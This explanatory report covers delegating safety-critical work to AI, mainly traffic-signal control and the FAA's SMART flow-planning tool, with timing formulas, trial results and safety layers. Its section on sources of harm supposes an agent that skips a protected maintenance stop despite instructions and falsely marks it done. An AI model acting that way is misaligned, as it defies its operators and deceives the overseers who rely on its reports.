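# Delegating safety-critical infrastructure tasks to AI systems: traffic control, farm machinery, factory scheduling and fire-safety enforcement

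## What it means to hand a safety-critical task to an AI system

Delegating a safety-critical task to an AI system means letting software make, or help make, decisions that can injure people or destroy property if they are wrong or not made. Cities, aviation authorities, farms, factories and fire departments all do this to some extent, and most of the decisions are small and frequent. At an intersection, the decision is which approach gets the next green light and for how long. A flight planner decides whether an aircraft still at the gate should take a longer route around a thunderstorm. A tractor with no one in the cab has to stop if the shape ahead is a person and keep going if it is weeds. A factory has to decide the order of forty jobs on one machine and when to stop the machine for maintenance. A fire department that can visit only some of its buildings this year has to choose the next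 one.

### Four degrees of delegation

A handover can be partial, depending on how much the AI system decides. The system *advises* when it recommends an action and people carry it out themselves. It *acts after approval* when it prepares an action and executes it once a person agrees. It *acts within fixed limits* when nobody approves each action but people have set limits beforehand that it cannot exceed. It *acts alone* when it needs no approval and has no preset limits.

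Traffic signals are already managed at three of these degrees. Since 2024 Boston's engineers have taken suggestions from Google's Project Green Light, which infers a junction's signal sequence from how phones move through it and proposes small changes, such as shifting five seconds of green from one traffic movement to another. The software has no connection to the signal controllers. Engineers read the proposal on a dashboard and make the change themselves, as the city's former Chief of Streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, explains in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Google's *Green Light* page describes the same review for its partner cities generally. Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026 that will run to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

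Miovision (2026), a Canadian vendor, sells a product that delegates one step more. Engineers review a new timing plan, and the software then sends the approved plan to the controllers in the street. About 170 Israeli junctions have no approval step. Cameras there measure queues up to 100 metres back, and an algorithm retimes the signal immediately (Globes, *The solution for Israel's jammed roads*). In Beijing's Haidian district, a system at 19 junctions lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic backs up, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). If the controller enforces that range, the range is a simple example of a fixed limit.

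In air traffic flow planning, AI only gives advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, a planning tool, around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced in November that it was extending the tool to all 22 of its regional control centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists study the output and send recommendations to a national command centre. The centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or refuse them. Airlines can also refuse a reroute, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

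The other tasks give the system different amounts of authority, but none lets it act alone. A driverless tractor acts within fixed limits. The farmer sets the field boundary and the job, and the tractor steers and stops by itself. Factory scheduling software typically acts after approval, once a planner releases the schedule to the shop floor, though a plant can also let it reorder jobs between planning rounds. In fire inspection, a model provides advice by ranking buildings, and the department decides where to send people.

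Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They also divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. SMART is heavily automated in the early stages, where it combines about 200 streams of data, and not at all in the last.

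The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws the lines differently, using levels from 0 to 3 in a conference paper (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it takes automatic decisions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Level 3 includes operations where EASA describes the human user as remote or absent. The scale is based largely on the person's role in the operation, whereas the four degrees are based on what the system may do without asking. EASA's scale is for aviation, but a tractor working a fenced field while its owner is at lunch would come close to Level 3, even though it acts within fixed limits.

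On either scale, a person's place in the sequence is a poor guide to how much that person checks. EASA cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user, lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for systems that ask permission only at risky moments. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations. Good advice and careful review could produce that rate, but so could inattentive review. A figure from Boston is more informative. Engineers there approved every change before making it, but the city reversed the changes at about a third of the locations after measurements showed that they had brought no improvement or had done some harm.

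### Narrow systems and language-model agents

Most of the systems now doing this work are narrow. Some are trained predictors, which learn from past records to estimate one thing, such as how many aircraft will need to cross a section of airspace at four o'clock. Others are optimisers, which search through many possible plans for the one with the best score. Miovision's optimiser uses a genetic algorithm, a method that scores a batch of candidate timing plans, recombines and alters the better ones, scores the results and repeats. Many products combine the two, using a forecast as input to the search. SMART is also narrow. It uses predictive AI and machine learning but no generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*.

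Developers are now trying language models in some of the same jobs. An agent built on such a model takes an instruction in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and calls other software to carry them out. Miovision's new product adds a generative assistant to its optimiser. The assistant identifies junctions that perform badly and explains why, the optimiser's genetic algorithm writes the new plan, and an engineer approves it. The language model therefore influences which junctions get attention but does not set the green times.

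Beijing has gone further with its Haidian system, which uses what Beijing Daily calls a large model to analyse traffic and generate about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. The Chinese term covers language models and other large networks. A later Beijing Daily report, *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), describes the deployment at the 13 junctions in the district's Sidaokou area as the city's first use of such a model in signal control.

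A successful trial of a signal optimiser is no evidence about an agent in the same job, because the two are different kinds of system. The optimiser can output only a timing plan, and an engineer can list in advance every way in which a timing plan can be bad. An agent can take any action that its access allows. It may also respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and it can produce plausible but false statements, which is why CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, advised in joint guidance of 2025 against using language models for safety decisions about industrial equipment.

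### Equipment, objectives and what stands behind them

Six terms recur in all five fields.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational technology | The computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office systems | The cabinet at a junction that switches the lamps |
| Functional safety | The part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, including when something in it fails | A tractor brakes when its camera loses power |
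| Independent safety layer | A simple device or rule, separate from the AI system, that blocks dangerous actions whatever the AI system commands | A monitor sets the whole junction flashing if two conflicting greens light up |
| Fallback | The older automatic method or manual work that takes over when the AI system is off or fails | Signals return to a fixed timetable |
| Objective | The quantity that a system's builders design or train it to raise or lower | Total vehicle delay at a junction |
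| Drift | Loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the data a model learned from | A traffic forecast from before a new stadium opened |

Boston's standards give pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot crosswalk, however many cars are waiting. This minimum is an independent safety layer if the signal controller enforces it by itself, but if it exists only as a setting inside the optimiser, a fault in the optimiser can leave pedestrians with less time to cross.

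Objectives deserve the same close reading, because a system that makes a safety-critical decision may have no safety objective. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that SMART's purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA's own leaflet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, gives the goal as zero delays at the start of the day, but it also claims that the tool helps controllers keep aircraft safely separated. Having fewer conflicts to resolve may well make a controller's work safer, but that would be a side effect of the objective, and a measured fall in delay would not demonstrate it.

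### Five sources of harm

The most familiar source is *malfunction*, in which the AI system, or something that supplies its inputs, does not work as its designers intended. Franklin-Hodge reports that Green Light sometimes infers the wrong signal sequence, especially at complicated junctions where many roads meet. Boston depends on its engineers to notice these errors. Some of the improvements Green Light identified turned out to be symptoms of broken vehicle detectors or badly configured signal plans. Drift is a malfunction that develops slowly, without anything visibly breaking.

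With a *misspecified objective*, every part of the system works but the result is still bad, because the objective omits or misweighs something the owners care about. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a busy junction near a train station, where a longer signal cycle might move more cars but would also keep pedestrians waiting, although they are the street's main users. Eitan Silberstein of Netivei Israel, the state company that runs the Israeli signals, made a similar point about drivers, telling Globes that saving 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses the time at the next. Better software does not fix this problem, because it only optimises more effectively for the wrong objective. Franklin-Hodge considers the balance between pedestrians and drivers a choice of values, which city leaders should not hand over.

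*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims other than those its owners intended, even when it is capable of doing what they want. From outside, it resembles a misspecified objective. If a factory scheduling program keeps skipping a maintenance stop because nobody set a penalty for skipping it, its objective is misspecified, and adding the penalty solves the problem. If an agent has clear instructions to protect the stop but skips it anyway and marks it as done, the problem is misalignment, and rewriting the instructions may change nothing. Misalignment of this kind hardly arises for an optimiser with a single score to improve, and the evidence for it comes from language-model systems.

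An *attack* is deliberate interference. If a system times traffic signals by phone movements, someone could make an empty street look jammed by reporting false positions from many phones. An intruder with access to the signal controllers could change the signals directly.

*Loss of service* means that the AI system, or the network it depends on, stops. On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted all departures in the United States for more than four hours. The Watchers reported in *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026) that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed overloaded switches and routers that gave inconsistent data. By that evening, airlines had delayed more than 10,000 flights and cancelled 5,000, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

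SMART's maker denied any connection, and Duffy's explanation points to old communications equipment, but the case is still useful. The fallback, keeping aircraft on the ground, was safe but extremely expensive, and an AI system that relied on the same network would not have helped. Officials also took some hours to say they saw no sign of an attack. The five sources can look alike during a failure, and people have to respond before they know which one they face. The lasting remedies, however, are not interchangeable. Encryption does not fix a bad objective, and a more accurate forecast does not help when the line that carries it is down.

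### Why fire inspection counts

A list that ranks buildings for fire inspection is safety-critical even though it controls no equipment, because a missing decision can injure people as surely as a wrong one. The list sits on an office computer, outside operational technology, and functional safety standards for brakes and relays do not cover it. Suppose a model places a boarding house near the bottom of the list. No inspector comes, so a chained exit and a dead alarm go unfixed. For years the building's record looks the same as a safe building's, since most dangerous buildings do not burn in any given year. If a fire then kills people, few will trace the deaths to a list made three years earlier.

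If an autonomous tractor fails to detect a person and hits them, its owner learns of the error immediately. A fire department that uses a model to choose which buildings to inspect rarely learns that the model missed a dangerous one, because the department finds violations only in the buildings it enters. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and it biases any model trained on the inspection records. The usual kind of independent safety layer doesn't help, because it blocks dangerous actions and the error here is a failure to act. The nearest equivalent is a rule that requires an inspection regardless of the model's score, such as a maximum number of years between visits.

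EASA proposes a test for aviation that also applies well to other fields. A tool may need no formal qualification if people independently verify all of its output, but if they rely on unverified output in safety work, the tool should meet a standard proportionate to the risk. When a tool ranks buildings for fire inspection, its output is only partly verified, because inspectors visit the buildings at the top of the list and nobody checks the ones at the bottom.

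### The order of the steps

EASA advises aviation authorities to have applicants describe a system's function, limits, human role, data, evidence and later monitoring before anyone discusses how to approve it. The same order suits a traffic department or a farm. The work starts with describing how people do the task now, which decision the AI system would take over, and to what degree.

The next step is to work out the worst failure, including the case in which the system pursues its objective perfectly and the objective is wrong. This has to come before the design of limits and fallbacks, since nobody can build a safety layer without knowing what it must block. Evidence and law come after that. A person who has already worked out the worst failure will see that a trial that measured average delay cannot settle a question about pedestrians.

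If the handover goes ahead, it needs supervisors with the time, information and authority to refuse what the system proposes. Someone also needs to monitor reliance, the degree to which people could no longer do the task adequately without the AI system. Reliance grows without obvious signs while everything works, so staff have to practise the fallback while some of them still remember how to run it.

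## Road traffic signals

A traffic signal makes conflicting streams of traffic take turns on the same piece of road. A *phase* is a set of movements that can have green together, such as both directions of a main road. The *cycle* is the time the signal takes to serve every phase once, and the *green split* is each phase's share of the green time. The *clearance times* between phases consist of a yellow light, then a second or two of red on every approach.

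### From detection to green

The signal controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet, first needs data on who is waiting. Many junctions get this from wire loops buried in the road, which register that a vehicle is present but cannot distinguish a cyclist from a truck. Manchester, New Hampshire, has installed cameras that classify road users and measure their speed at 22 junctions, according to Kurrant's *City Of Manchester Activates Smart Traffic Signals*, a trade-press report.

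The controller uses such measurements to choose the next phase and its length. An AI system can take over that choice and also change the cycle and the split. It should have no control over the clearance times. A driver who is too close to stop when the yellow appears needs that time to get across. At 50 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in two seconds, about the width of a large junction. A program designed to reduce delay will shorten the clearance times if it can, because hardly any traffic enters the junction during them.

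In El Salvador City, Philippines, Maureal and colleagues tested a controller that avoids this problem. It reallocates green time every cycle but doesn't change the cycle length, clearance times or pedestrian timings that engineers set.

Somebody still has to check that the protected values are right. *San Anselmo Sir Francis Drake Blvd*, a summary from the regional transport commission (MTC), reports that engineers retiming signals by conventional means in San Anselmo, California, raised the minimum green at 14 junctions so that stopped cyclists could clear the road, and lengthened pedestrian intervals at two to follow the state's manual. An AI system installed before that review would have operated within limits that were too short.

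### The conflict monitor

The cabinet also holds a *conflict monitor*, which some documents call a malfunction management unit. It checks the lit lamps against a list of the greens that may appear together, and plays no part in timing. If it detects a forbidden combination, it sets the whole junction flashing until a technician fixes the problem, as Jefferson County, Colorado's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* explains. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, part of the Texas transport department's guidance, calls for flashing red on every approach after a malfunction, but allows a mix of yellow and red during maintenance. Flashing red slows traffic, but it makes every driver stop before entering. WSDOT (2024), the transport department of Washington State, has a written test method for the monitor.

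Because the monitor checks only which lamps are lit, it protects equally against a bad optimiser and a short circuit, but that protection is narrow. Jefferson County mentions that accidents and strong winds sometimes turn a signal head towards the wrong street, which a monitor that checks lamp circuits would not detect. It also would not react if a side street stayed red for ten minutes, an ambulance was stuck in a queue, the walk light ended before a slow walker reached the kerb, or a queue grew back through the previous junction, because every combination of lights in those cases is on the permitted list. Anyone buying an AI controller should also ask whether the monitor in the cabinet checks the length of the yellow, rather than assume it does.

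### Fixed timing and Webster's formula

The simplest way to time a signal is a fixed timetable. Engineers count the traffic, work out the length of the signal cycle and how to split it between traffic movements, and load the plan into the controller. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* calls for separate plans for different times of day and for weekends.

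A short cycle loses too much time to changes of phase, while a long one leaves everybody waiting for a turn. According to the University of Idaho, the most prevalent way of finding the cycle with the least delay is Webster's formula:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

Here C is the cycle in seconds and L is the time lost in each cycle as queues start up and the junction clears. Y measures how full the junction is. To calculate it, engineers divide the flow in each phase's busiest lane by the flow that lane could discharge under continuous green, then add the results for all phases.

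For example, at a junction with three phases, the busiest lane in the first phase might carry 700 vehicles an hour and be able to discharge 1,750, a ratio of 0.40. If the other phases have ratios of 0.20 and 0.15, the sum, Y, is 0.75. With 12 seconds of lost time, the cycle is (1.5 × 12 + 5) / 0.25, or 92 seconds. That leaves 80 seconds of green, which is divided in proportion to the ratios, so the phases get about 43, 21 and 16 seconds.

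Engineers then check that each green is long enough to clear its queue. A rule from the University of Idaho allows 2.1 seconds per vehicle, a 10% margin and 3.7 seconds for the queue to start moving, so eight vehicles need about 22 seconds. Engineers must check crossing times separately because the formula doesn't account for pedestrians. The third phase's 16 seconds is less than the 20 that Boston's standards require for a 45-foot crosswalk, so an engineer would have to lengthen the phase.

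The formula also has no term for collisions. If someone cuts the lost time from 12 seconds to 9, the recommended cycle drops to 74 seconds and the predicted delay falls, even if the three seconds were taken from the yellow light.

The formula also fails when a junction is nearly full. At Y = 0.95 it gives a cycle of 460 seconds, whereas Skill-Lync's *Webster's Signal Timing Formula* lists the typical upper limit as 90 to 120 seconds. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* explains that the method was meant for isolated junctions with fixed timing and spare capacity.

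A fixed signal plan cannot respond to unusual traffic. Older adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS adjust to it by collecting detector data from the whole network and sending new settings back to the junctions. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, point out that these systems need more communication and computing as the network grows, and that a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area.

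### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control needs no central computer and no forecast. At each decision, the junction's controller scores each phase by subtracting the queue already on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter it, and gives the green to the highest score. If 12 vehicles are waiting for one phase and 10 are queuing on the road they would enter, that phase scores 2. Another phase with 7 vehicles waiting and 1 on the road ahead scores 6, so it gets the green despite its shorter queue because the road ahead is less congested.

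In the full version, the controller weights the downstream queues by the share of drivers expected to make each turn. For each movement, it multiplies the difference between the upstream queue and the weighted downstream queues by the rate at which vehicles can make that movement. It then adds the results for all the movements in each phase and picks the phase with the highest total.

Tassiulas and Ephremides devised max-pressure control in 1992 for radio networks, where the queues consist of data packets. Varaiya later proved that max-pressure can keep a road network's queues from growing without limit if any timing scheme can. The proof shows that once the queues are long enough, the expected change in the sum of their squared lengths is negative at every step, so the queues cannot keep growing.

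That guarantee concerns vehicles, and it depends on assumptions that Al Asif and colleagues list. The important one for safety is that a queue takes up no space. On a real street, a block might be full with 20 cars. If 30 vehicles are waiting to enter it, the simple rule scores the phase 10 and may give it a green that nobody can use. Drivers who go anyway can end up stopped across the junction, in the path of cross traffic and ambulances.

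*sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of signal controllers for simulation, describes one remedy, which is to divide each queue by the number of vehicles its road can hold. If the 30 waiting vehicles are on a road with room for 60, the phase now scores 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, which is lower than almost any other phase. Other versions give a movement no weight when the road ahead is full.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from proofs and simulations. In *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015), simulated travel time along a diversion route was 27% lower than with fixed timing, falling from 650 to 475 seconds. A field trial that Al Asif and colleagues cite, which used travel times instead of queue lengths, found a 4% reduction against an optimised fixed plan. The methods and streets differ, so the gap does not measure how much simulations exaggerate. However, a city whose fixed plan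 is already good should expect a reduction closer to 4%. Performance also depends on ordinary settings such as the interval between decisions. When Al Asif and colleagues simulated six versions on a grid of 64 junctions, the best interval differed substantially between versions.

### Controllers that learn

With reinforcement learning, a program learns a rule for timing signals by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step it receives data such as queue lengths, delays and the state of neighbouring signals, and chooses a phase. It then gets a numerical reward, typically higher when delay falls, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded choices more likely. Because it learns good timing only from that reward, a harm that the reward leaves out has no influence on the result.

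The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarises a study that modelled 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue using public traffic counts. Researchers trained a controller that accounted for congestion further upstream. The total time vehicles spent in the network fell from about 2,303 hours under the city's plan to 1,878, a reduction of about 18%. The study involved no real drivers, and its results depended on the simulated traffic demand and street layout.

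Learned signal controllers can do badly on streets they were not trained on. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five such controllers on one simulated grid and tested them on traffic data from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. On the first Jinan data set, the average trip took 453 seconds with fixed timing and 274 with max-pressure, both traditional methods. With the learned controllers, it took between 347 and 663 seconds. The learned controllers outperformed the traditional methods once the researchers trained them on each test data set, which suggests that a city would need to retrain such a controller after a major change to its streets.

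Language models are the newest candidates for controlling traffic signals. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* traces their move from assisting traffic engineers to operating signals directly. As controllers, they receive traffic data as text and reason about it to choose a signal phase.

Traffic-R1 is a small model of this kind, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its developers first trained it on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved an action, rewarding it when its answer matched that action and followed the required format. They then had it control a simulated grid of 16 junctions, with a reward based on queues and waiting times.

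In the tests, the model could only choose among four phases, each with a fixed 15-second green followed by fixed clearance times. An engineer can therefore list its possible outputs, just as for an optimiser, but its reasons are harder to check. Training usually rewards the final choice, and *ProcessLight* (2026) shows how this can reinforce wrong reasoning steps when the chosen phase is right. An operator who reads a sensible explanation cannot conclude that it produced the decision. To address this, *ProcessLight* supervises the individual steps during training.

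Across the five test data sets, average travel time was 1.5% to 7% lower under Traffic-R1 than under max-pressure. The reductions in waiting time were larger, ranging from 5% on one Jinan data set to about half on one from Hangzhou. In ordinary traffic, max-pressure, a formula that an engineer can work through by hand, came close to the language model on travel time.

The model's advantage was larger for emergency vehicles. In a simulation where they made up 5% of the traffic, their average trip took 216 seconds under the model and 288 under max-pressure. But plain max-pressure gives ambulances no priority, so a fairer comparison would have included a simple rule that clears the way for them. The researchers also gave the model 200 written incidents, such as crashes and people running into the road, and compared its answers with what traffic managers had done. The two matched 85% of the time.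 The score does not separate harmless differences from dangerous ones, and a city would need that distinction before letting the model act without approval.

Traffic-R1 has also run real signals, at ten junctions in a Chinese city that the researchers do not name. Zou and colleagues published the work at a conference in July 2026, and their main claims were that queues fell by more than 5% and operators' workload by half. Their six-week comparison with manual control gives somewhat different figures. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1. Working time fell from over two hours to over half an hour, which also gives operators less practice at the work. The results are self-reported, and some of the researchers work for the company PCITECH. The study compared the model with human operators but not with max-pressure, and the researchers say they could not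 analyse in detail how often false outputs make the model unstable on a large scale.

### What the street trials measured

San Anselmo's busiest junction, the Hub, has had an AI controller since August 2025. Cameras track cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, and the system simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second. It then chooses from a set of allowable signal plans, so it acts within fixed limits. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that the system cut time in traffic by about 30%.

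The local accounts are more cautious. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* reports that the figure of over 30% came from an initial analysis by the system's maker and applied to peak hours. A town official called the data imperfect and said the town was redoing its traffic study to get a like-for-like comparison. In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the public works director put the reduction at about 25% at peak time and the saving at 90 hours a day over 65,000 vehicles, or five seconds per vehicle. This is a before-and-after comparison at one junction, so the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime are also attributed to the system.

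Maureal's trial used the same design at three junctions and found 18% to 32% less delay per vehicle. The old plan used a fixed 125-second cycle, and the trial did not measure how much of the gain an engineer could have achieved by recalculating that plan. Kurrant reports a federal benchmark in which adaptive signals improve travel time, delay and emissions by more than 10% on average, and by more than 50% only where the existing timing is badly out of date.

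INRIX, an outside traffic analytics company, evaluated the signal changes that Boston's engineers made based on recommendations from Google's Green Light. It found average reductions of 13.5% in delay and 20% in unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. Boston reversed its changes at about a third of locations, and if INRIX excluded those, the typical recommendation reduced delay by less than 13.5%.

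Shanghai has a much larger deployment, but there is less information about how its effects were measured. Police there say that an AI model at 360 junctions raised average speeds by 12.9%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026), and the city planned to reach 1,800 junctions by the end of October. The announcement describes no comparison group or baseline period. In its most striking example, average speed near a hospital rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h after the system identified the full car park as the main cause of congestion. The remedy was a tidal lane, whose direction changes with demand, so the gain is not evidence about signal timing.

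Beijing's Tongzhou district reports that speeds rose 15.6% and travel times on major roads fell 32.5%, according to *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light*, a summary from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. The two figures can hardly describe the same trips, since a 15.6% rise in speed shortens a trip by about 13.5%. North Carolina has AI software on 2,500 signals to help its engineers, but Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals* (2025) takes its description of the software from the vendor and gives no measured results.

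None of these trials reported crash counts. The Tongzhou trial reported "fewer conflicts" without giving a number or defining the term. Manchester may eventually report them, because its engineering consultants recorded the crash history of 31 candidate junctions before the cameras went live in July 2026. Those junctions averaged six crashes a year each, about four of which involved a driver who ran a red light.

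Those numbers help explain why crash results are slow to arrive. A junction that averages six crashes a year can easily have three or nine in a given year by chance, so detecting even a large change at a single site like the Hub would take many years. Manchester's 22 junctions together might have about 130 crashes a year, enough for a fall of a fifth to begin to stand out from chance variation. The consultants have already estimated that avoided crashes and reduced idling are worth $20 million a year to residents, but they have not published their method.

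### When less vehicle delay means longer waits on foot

Most of these trials measured effects on vehicles, and often only on those using the main road. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) reports that morning traffic on one Californian road sped up from 16 to 22 miles per hour, but gives no figures for side streets or pedestrians. In San Jose, bus trips became 20% faster after the city set its signals to extend greens or shorten reds for approaching buses, according to Local News Matters' *AI traffic lights speed up San Jose buses* (2026). The added wait for people on the cross streets is also part of the result, and it can be large.

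Suppose a main road carries 1,200 vehicles an hour on two lanes, each able to discharge 1,750 an hour. One car a minute arrives on a side street, and pedestrians can cross the main road only while the side street has green. Giving the side street green stops the main road for 30 seconds, 20 for the crossing and a total of 10 for clearance before and after. About 15 main-road vehicles then lose an average of 15 seconds each, for a total delay of 225 vehicle-seconds.

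If the controller does this every T seconds, main-road drivers lose an average of 225/T vehicle-seconds per second. Side-street drivers wait T/2 on average, and one arrives every 60 seconds, so they lose T/120. The total delay is lowest when T is the square root of 225 × 120, or about 164 seconds. A pedestrian who arrives just as the 20-second crossing period ends therefore waits 144 seconds. Fifty pedestrians would wait as long as one, because the total leaves out pedestrians' waiting time. The best interval grows to about 520 seconds if a side-street car arrives only every ten minutes, and if none arrive, the controller minimises delay by never letting pedestrians cross.

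Setting a maximum wait fixes this. If nobody may wait more than 70 seconds, the crossing has to open at least every 90 seconds. The average delay for main-road drivers rises from 4.1 to 7.5 seconds, while side-street drivers wait less, so total vehicle delay rises by 19%. A trial that measured only vehicle delay would record this change as a loss about as large as the entire gain in the Toronto simulation.

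Al Asif and colleagues describe a version of max-pressure control in which the controller records how long each pedestrian crossing has been unavailable. When that time reaches a preset limit, the controller opens the crossing, together with the highest-scoring vehicle phase that does not conflict with it. In simulations, lower limits cut pedestrian delay substantially but increased vehicle delay and reduced capacity. A similar limit on how long any phase can go unserved protects drivers on side streets from long waits.

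Another approach counts pedestrians and adds them to the score. In simulation, this produced less total delay per person than the maximum-wait rule. But one person at a busy crossing adds very little to a score dominated by queues of cars, so counting people does not guarantee that someone alone late at night will get across. One design in the review also counts bicycles and other non-motor vehicles, but drops them when motor queues fill more than 85% of the available space, which is when the weighting matters most. A city that adopts a weighted score therefore still needs a maximum-wait rule.

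### False and faulty sensor data

Adaptive signals rely on sensor data, and a small error can change a decision. In the earlier max-pressure example, a phase with 12 vehicles waiting and 10 ahead scored 2 and lost to a phase that scored 6. If the data include five extra waiting vehicles that do not exist, the first phase scores 7 and wins. The result is the same whether the false vehicles come from a broken loop, a camera dazzled by low sun or someone deliberately sending false positions.

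Missing data can do as much harm as false data. Some controllers estimate queues from vehicles that transmit their position. Al Asif and colleagues report that one such method performed worse in simulation when few vehicles transmitted or when the share varied widely between streets. If most vehicles on a street do not transmit, the street can look empty and get less green time than it needs. Averages can also hide a blockage. If one lane ahead is jammed and the others are clear, the average across lanes looks acceptable, and the controller may keep giving green to a queue whose first vehicle cannot move.

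Cities can catch some data errors by comparing sources, as Boston's engineers did when Green Light's suggestions led them to broken detectors. ITU says the Tongzhou system's remaining weaknesses include the completeness and accuracy of its data and its response to exceptional conditions.

Equipment in the signal cabinet can limit the damage from bad data. False queue readings can shift green time from one street to another, but they cannot produce conflicting greens without tripping the monitor, and they cannot shorten a yellow that the AI system does not control. A maximum wait for pedestrians is especially reliable when data is bad, because the controller needs only a clock and a record of when the crossing last opened.

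## Air traffic flow planning

Air traffic control combines two jobs. *Separation* means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. A controller does this minute by minute for one *sector*, a block of airspace, by following aircraft on a display and telling pilots to turn, climb or slow down. *Flow planning* means deciding how many aircraft will reach each sector, and when. Traffic managers do this hours ahead by delaying departures or changing routes, partly so that no controller has more aircraft than one person can follow.

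The US FAA has opened only flow planning to AI. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, argues that controllers keep the airspace safe by keeping aircraft apart at every stage of a flight, but that planning is badly organised because no FAA facility has a complete view of national air traffic, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). By that reasoning, software would help most with planning, and automating separation would put the part that already works at risk. Planning also leaves more time to catch mistakes. At noon, a traffic manager can question a doubtful forecast for four o'clock, while a controller may have only a minute or two to correct a bad instruction.

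The controllers' union made the same distinction. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), said in April 2026 that humans would separate aircraft and that they had lacked a system for managing the airspace before the day begins. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes him and reports that the tool is planned to start with cruising traffic at 24,000 feet and above.

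### The path of a recommendation

SMART, the FAA's planning tool, runs in the cloud alongside the agency's older systems. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), had already built a similar product called Flyways for airline dispatchers, the staff who plan an airline's routes.

The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, runway closures and controller staffing, to forecast how much traffic each part of the airspace will receive. Where it forecasts more traffic than controllers can handle, it suggests a remedy, usually a new route or departure time. If FAA specialists in Washington endorse the suggestion, the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, passes it to local managers, who accept or refuse it.

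Suppose SMART predicts at noon that a storm will push 20 aircraft into a sector that can handle 15. It might suggest routing three flights further west and holding two at the gate. If the local managers refuse, the flights keep their original plans and the managers have to reduce traffic in the sector some other way.

Recommendations can also reach flights through the airlines. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. His description doesn't make clear whether facility managers would recognise such a route as SMART's suggestion or see only an ordinary flight plan.

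### From contract to national use

The FAA announced on 22 June 2026 that it had chosen ASI for a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The contract covers Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace the command center's ageing traffic-flow system, and SMART, an enhancement within FMDS. Bedford said the FAA had picked out SMART as a part it could test with airlines while FMDS was still in development.

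Limited use began on 21 September at the three big airports around Washington. FedScoop reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, "We slow roll this," and that he expected travellers to see gradual improvement by the following summer.

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they noted that the chosen location was where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025. They had seen no safety evaluation, and several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked whether officials had signed a safety risk document, whether anyone had waived review steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during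 an outage. They also asked which measurements the FAA would use to judge whether a planned 90-day evaluation had succeeded.

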